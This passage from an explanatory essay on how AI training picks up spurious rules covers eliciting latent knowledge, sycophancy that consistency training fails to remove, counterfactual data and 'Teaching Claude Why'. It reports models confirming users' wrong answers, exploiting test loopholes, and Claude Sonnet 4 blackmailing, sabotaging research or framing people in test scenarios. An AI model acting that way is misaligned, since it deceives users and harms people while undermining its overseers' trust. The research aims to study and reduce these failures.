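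An ideal reasoner who began with even odds between the first two rules would end up favouring the wrong one. If it assumes that 40 per cent of the labels in the 50 difficult cases go against whichever rule is right, each label shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. The wrong rule has ten more labels in its favour, so its odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. More data from the same raters would make the problem worse. With ten times as much, there would be 200 right labels and 300 wrong ones, and the odds would be about 4 × 10^17 to 1.

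Correcting six of the wrong labels would give the truth a majority of 26 to 24. But a model that learned the proportions in its training data, as Tülu 3 did with its phrase, might still give the convincing falsehood in almost half of such cases.

Counting the examples might not reveal the problem. A researcher who shared the raters' mistaken beliefs would take the 30 falsehoods for true answers, class those examples as ambiguous, and report 20 disambiguating examples, all favouring honesty. This is worse than the random labelling errors discussed earlier, because a second reader with the same beliefs would agree with her.

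The last rule in the table is the hardest to rule out. Even the 20 correct labels record what a rater believed, so a learner that can predict individual raters will match every label. With better-informed raters, this rule would give fewer false answers, but their labels still could not refute it. To refute it, a developer needs labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement of the answer, such as the result of a later measurement.

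### Leaving out the doubtful cases

A cautious developer could train only on questions that people can answer with confidence. In the example, this might remove all 50 difficult cases. "Say what is true" and "say what raters believe" would then fit the remaining data equally well, and which rule the model learned would depend on its inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues describe training on confident answers as the first method one would try, and say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. They mostly set labelling mistakes aside because the problem remains without them.

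Researchers have proposed changing the learner's bias instead. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals that would penalise a reporter if it were useful for predicting people's judgements, because a human simulator presumably would be useful for that. But a scrambled human simulator could give the same answers without being useful for anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the system's knowledge, even the scrambled version could be simpler than the honest reporter, so a preference for simple reporters would not exclude it.

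Friedl et al. (2026) defined the problem precisely using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions, information and rewards affect each other. They describe the aim as training an agent to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things that people can't observe.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained language models to check users' answers to problems about greatest common divisors. The user was right in every training example, so the rules "agree with the user" and "say what is true" fit the data equally well. Some models then confirmed wrong answers in testing, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Africa and Mani excluded runs in which training had not produced the unwanted behaviour, so their main results do not show how often models learn the spurious rule.

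Researchers tested whether seven methods could improve models by making them more consistent, for example by training them on the answers in which they were most confident. These methods require no human labels, but none reliably reduced agreement with users' mistakes. Depending on the method, agreement fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs. A model that always agrees with the user is already consistent, so rewarding consistency does not train it to stop agreeing.

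The same methods usually reduced some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as exploiting loopholes in tests. They had little overall effect on models that judged restaurant reviews by a spurious cue, such as a mention of the ambience.

### Rewriting examples

If the right labels are known, a developer can create examples that separate the intended rule from a spurious one by editing an existing example just enough to change its label. For instance, the response to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" should reject the claim that he did. Replacing "airplane" with "separate condenser", which Watt did invent, keeps the form of the question but makes rejection wrong.

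Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested this approach on film reviews. They paid people to make positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, without unnecessary changes. The table shows how accurately a small network (a type of LSTM) then classified reviews as positive or negative.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
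|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained only on original reviews did barely better than guessing on the rewritten ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the editors had not changed. Those words could include the film's genre, if reviewers in the data tended to dislike horror films. After rewriting, the same horror film has one good review and one bad one, so its genre no longer predicts the label.

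Unlike an example added against one known rival, each pair of reviews is evidence against every cue that the editor leaves unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed. But the network trained only on rewritten reviews did badly on the originals, which suggests that it had learned some of the editors' own habits. Rewriting also costs money. Editors took about five minutes per review and earned 65 cents for each, although language models could now do much of this work.

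Rewriting does not solve the problem of convincing falsehoods, because an editor who believes the falsehood will produce a pair of examples with at least one wrong label.

### Removing a correlation

Once someone has found a cue, removing it from the data can be simple. Deleting "I hope it is correct" from the training answers stopped Tülu 3 from using the phrase. For invention questions, adding true claims is probably better than deleting false ones, because the added examples show the model when to accept a claim as well as when to reject it.

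A developer can also break a correlation by adding irrelevant variety to the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the data meant to make Claude 4 models helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary conversations, so the models had few examples of how to behave with access to tools, such as a program for sending email. The researchers added descriptions of tools that were no use for the task to some of the training conversations and made the background instructions more varied, but kept the users' requests the same. The model's behaviour then improved somewhat faster in tests where it acted on its own.

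A model's name can be a cue too. In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. It had apparently learned some of its good behaviour as a fact about that character rather than as a rule for every AI it might play.

### Teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on good actions with training on the reasons for them. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases on average.

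They first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved properly. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers to this kind of situation while instructing the model to consider its ethical obligations, and deleted the instruction before training. As before, every answer showed good behaviour, but more of the new ones explained why. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

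One explanation is that the plain examples fit several rules, including "act ethically" and "don't take the bait in a story like this". An answer whose reasons mention deception or people's right to make the final decision is much more probable under the broader rule, so the reasons provide evidence about where the behaviour should apply that the action alone does not. Kutasov and colleagues offer a similar explanation but haven't tested it directly. The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways.

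A data set of 3 million tokens produced roughly the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like situations, although it hardly resembled the tests. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model gave thoughtful answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19 per cent. The quality of the answers therefore mattered, but the rewriting could have changed the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

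Training on the advice data also led to better results in a wider assessment of the model's behaviour, whereas training on test-like situations had improved the test scores without a similar improvement elsewhere. Training on such situations also makes a good test score weaker evidence that the model has learned the broader rule, because a model that has learned only to avoid the bait will pass too.

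The results also show how an automatic judge can fail in unusual cases. Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, to select training examples. This worked even worse than selecting every example in which the AI behaved properly. They think the preference model was a poor judge of behaviour in these situations. It was part of Claude's ordinary training, so its scores could have been unreliable where the model being trained most needed guidance.

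Reasons can also come from documents instead of conversations. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well, its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 study that Anthropic also summarises, teaching models the content of a document like the constitution improved how they generalised from later training.

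These results don't mean that the problem is solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed, mostly in experiments on older and smaller models, that some data generalise much better than others, and who warned that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from people who study newer models and investigate their failures.

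Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. That makes it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning which rule it is following. A model might learn to give the right explanation and still act on a different rule, so developers also need to test how it acts in new situations.

### From one spurious cue to the next

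Nobody can find every spurious cue in a large data set, so it would help if learning to ignore some cues taught a model to ignore others. Yiwei Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, using models that answer questions about pictures. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue from real mistakes by GPT-4o. For instance, a model might say the weather is rainy because someone in a sunny picture is holding an umbrella.

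They made ten artificial pictures for each cue and trained two models on some of the cues. They tested the models on real pictures with cues absent from the training data, and on ordinary pictures. Guessing would give about 41 per cent.

| Training pictures | New cues: Llama | New cues: Qwen | Ordinary pictures: Llama | Ordinary pictures: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
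| Ordinary | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Misleading | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Both | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on misleading pictures roughly doubled the models' accuracy on new cues, but made them much worse at ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had depended on shortcuts to do well on ordinary pictures. The models may instead have learned a new spurious rule, "avoid the obvious answer", which fits the training data because the most obvious cue in every misleading picture suggests a wrong answer. This would be the same mistake Tülu 3 made when it learned from false inventions to reject true ones. Adding ordinary pictures, where the obvious answer is usually right, recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

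The new cues also partly resembled earlier ones. About 70 per cent of the 124 involved an object that often appears in a certain kind of scene or something prominent enough to distract from the rest of the picture. A model that learned to ignore one such object could plausibly ignore another. The experiment gives much less reason to expect that it would also stop treating formal vocabulary as a request for code.
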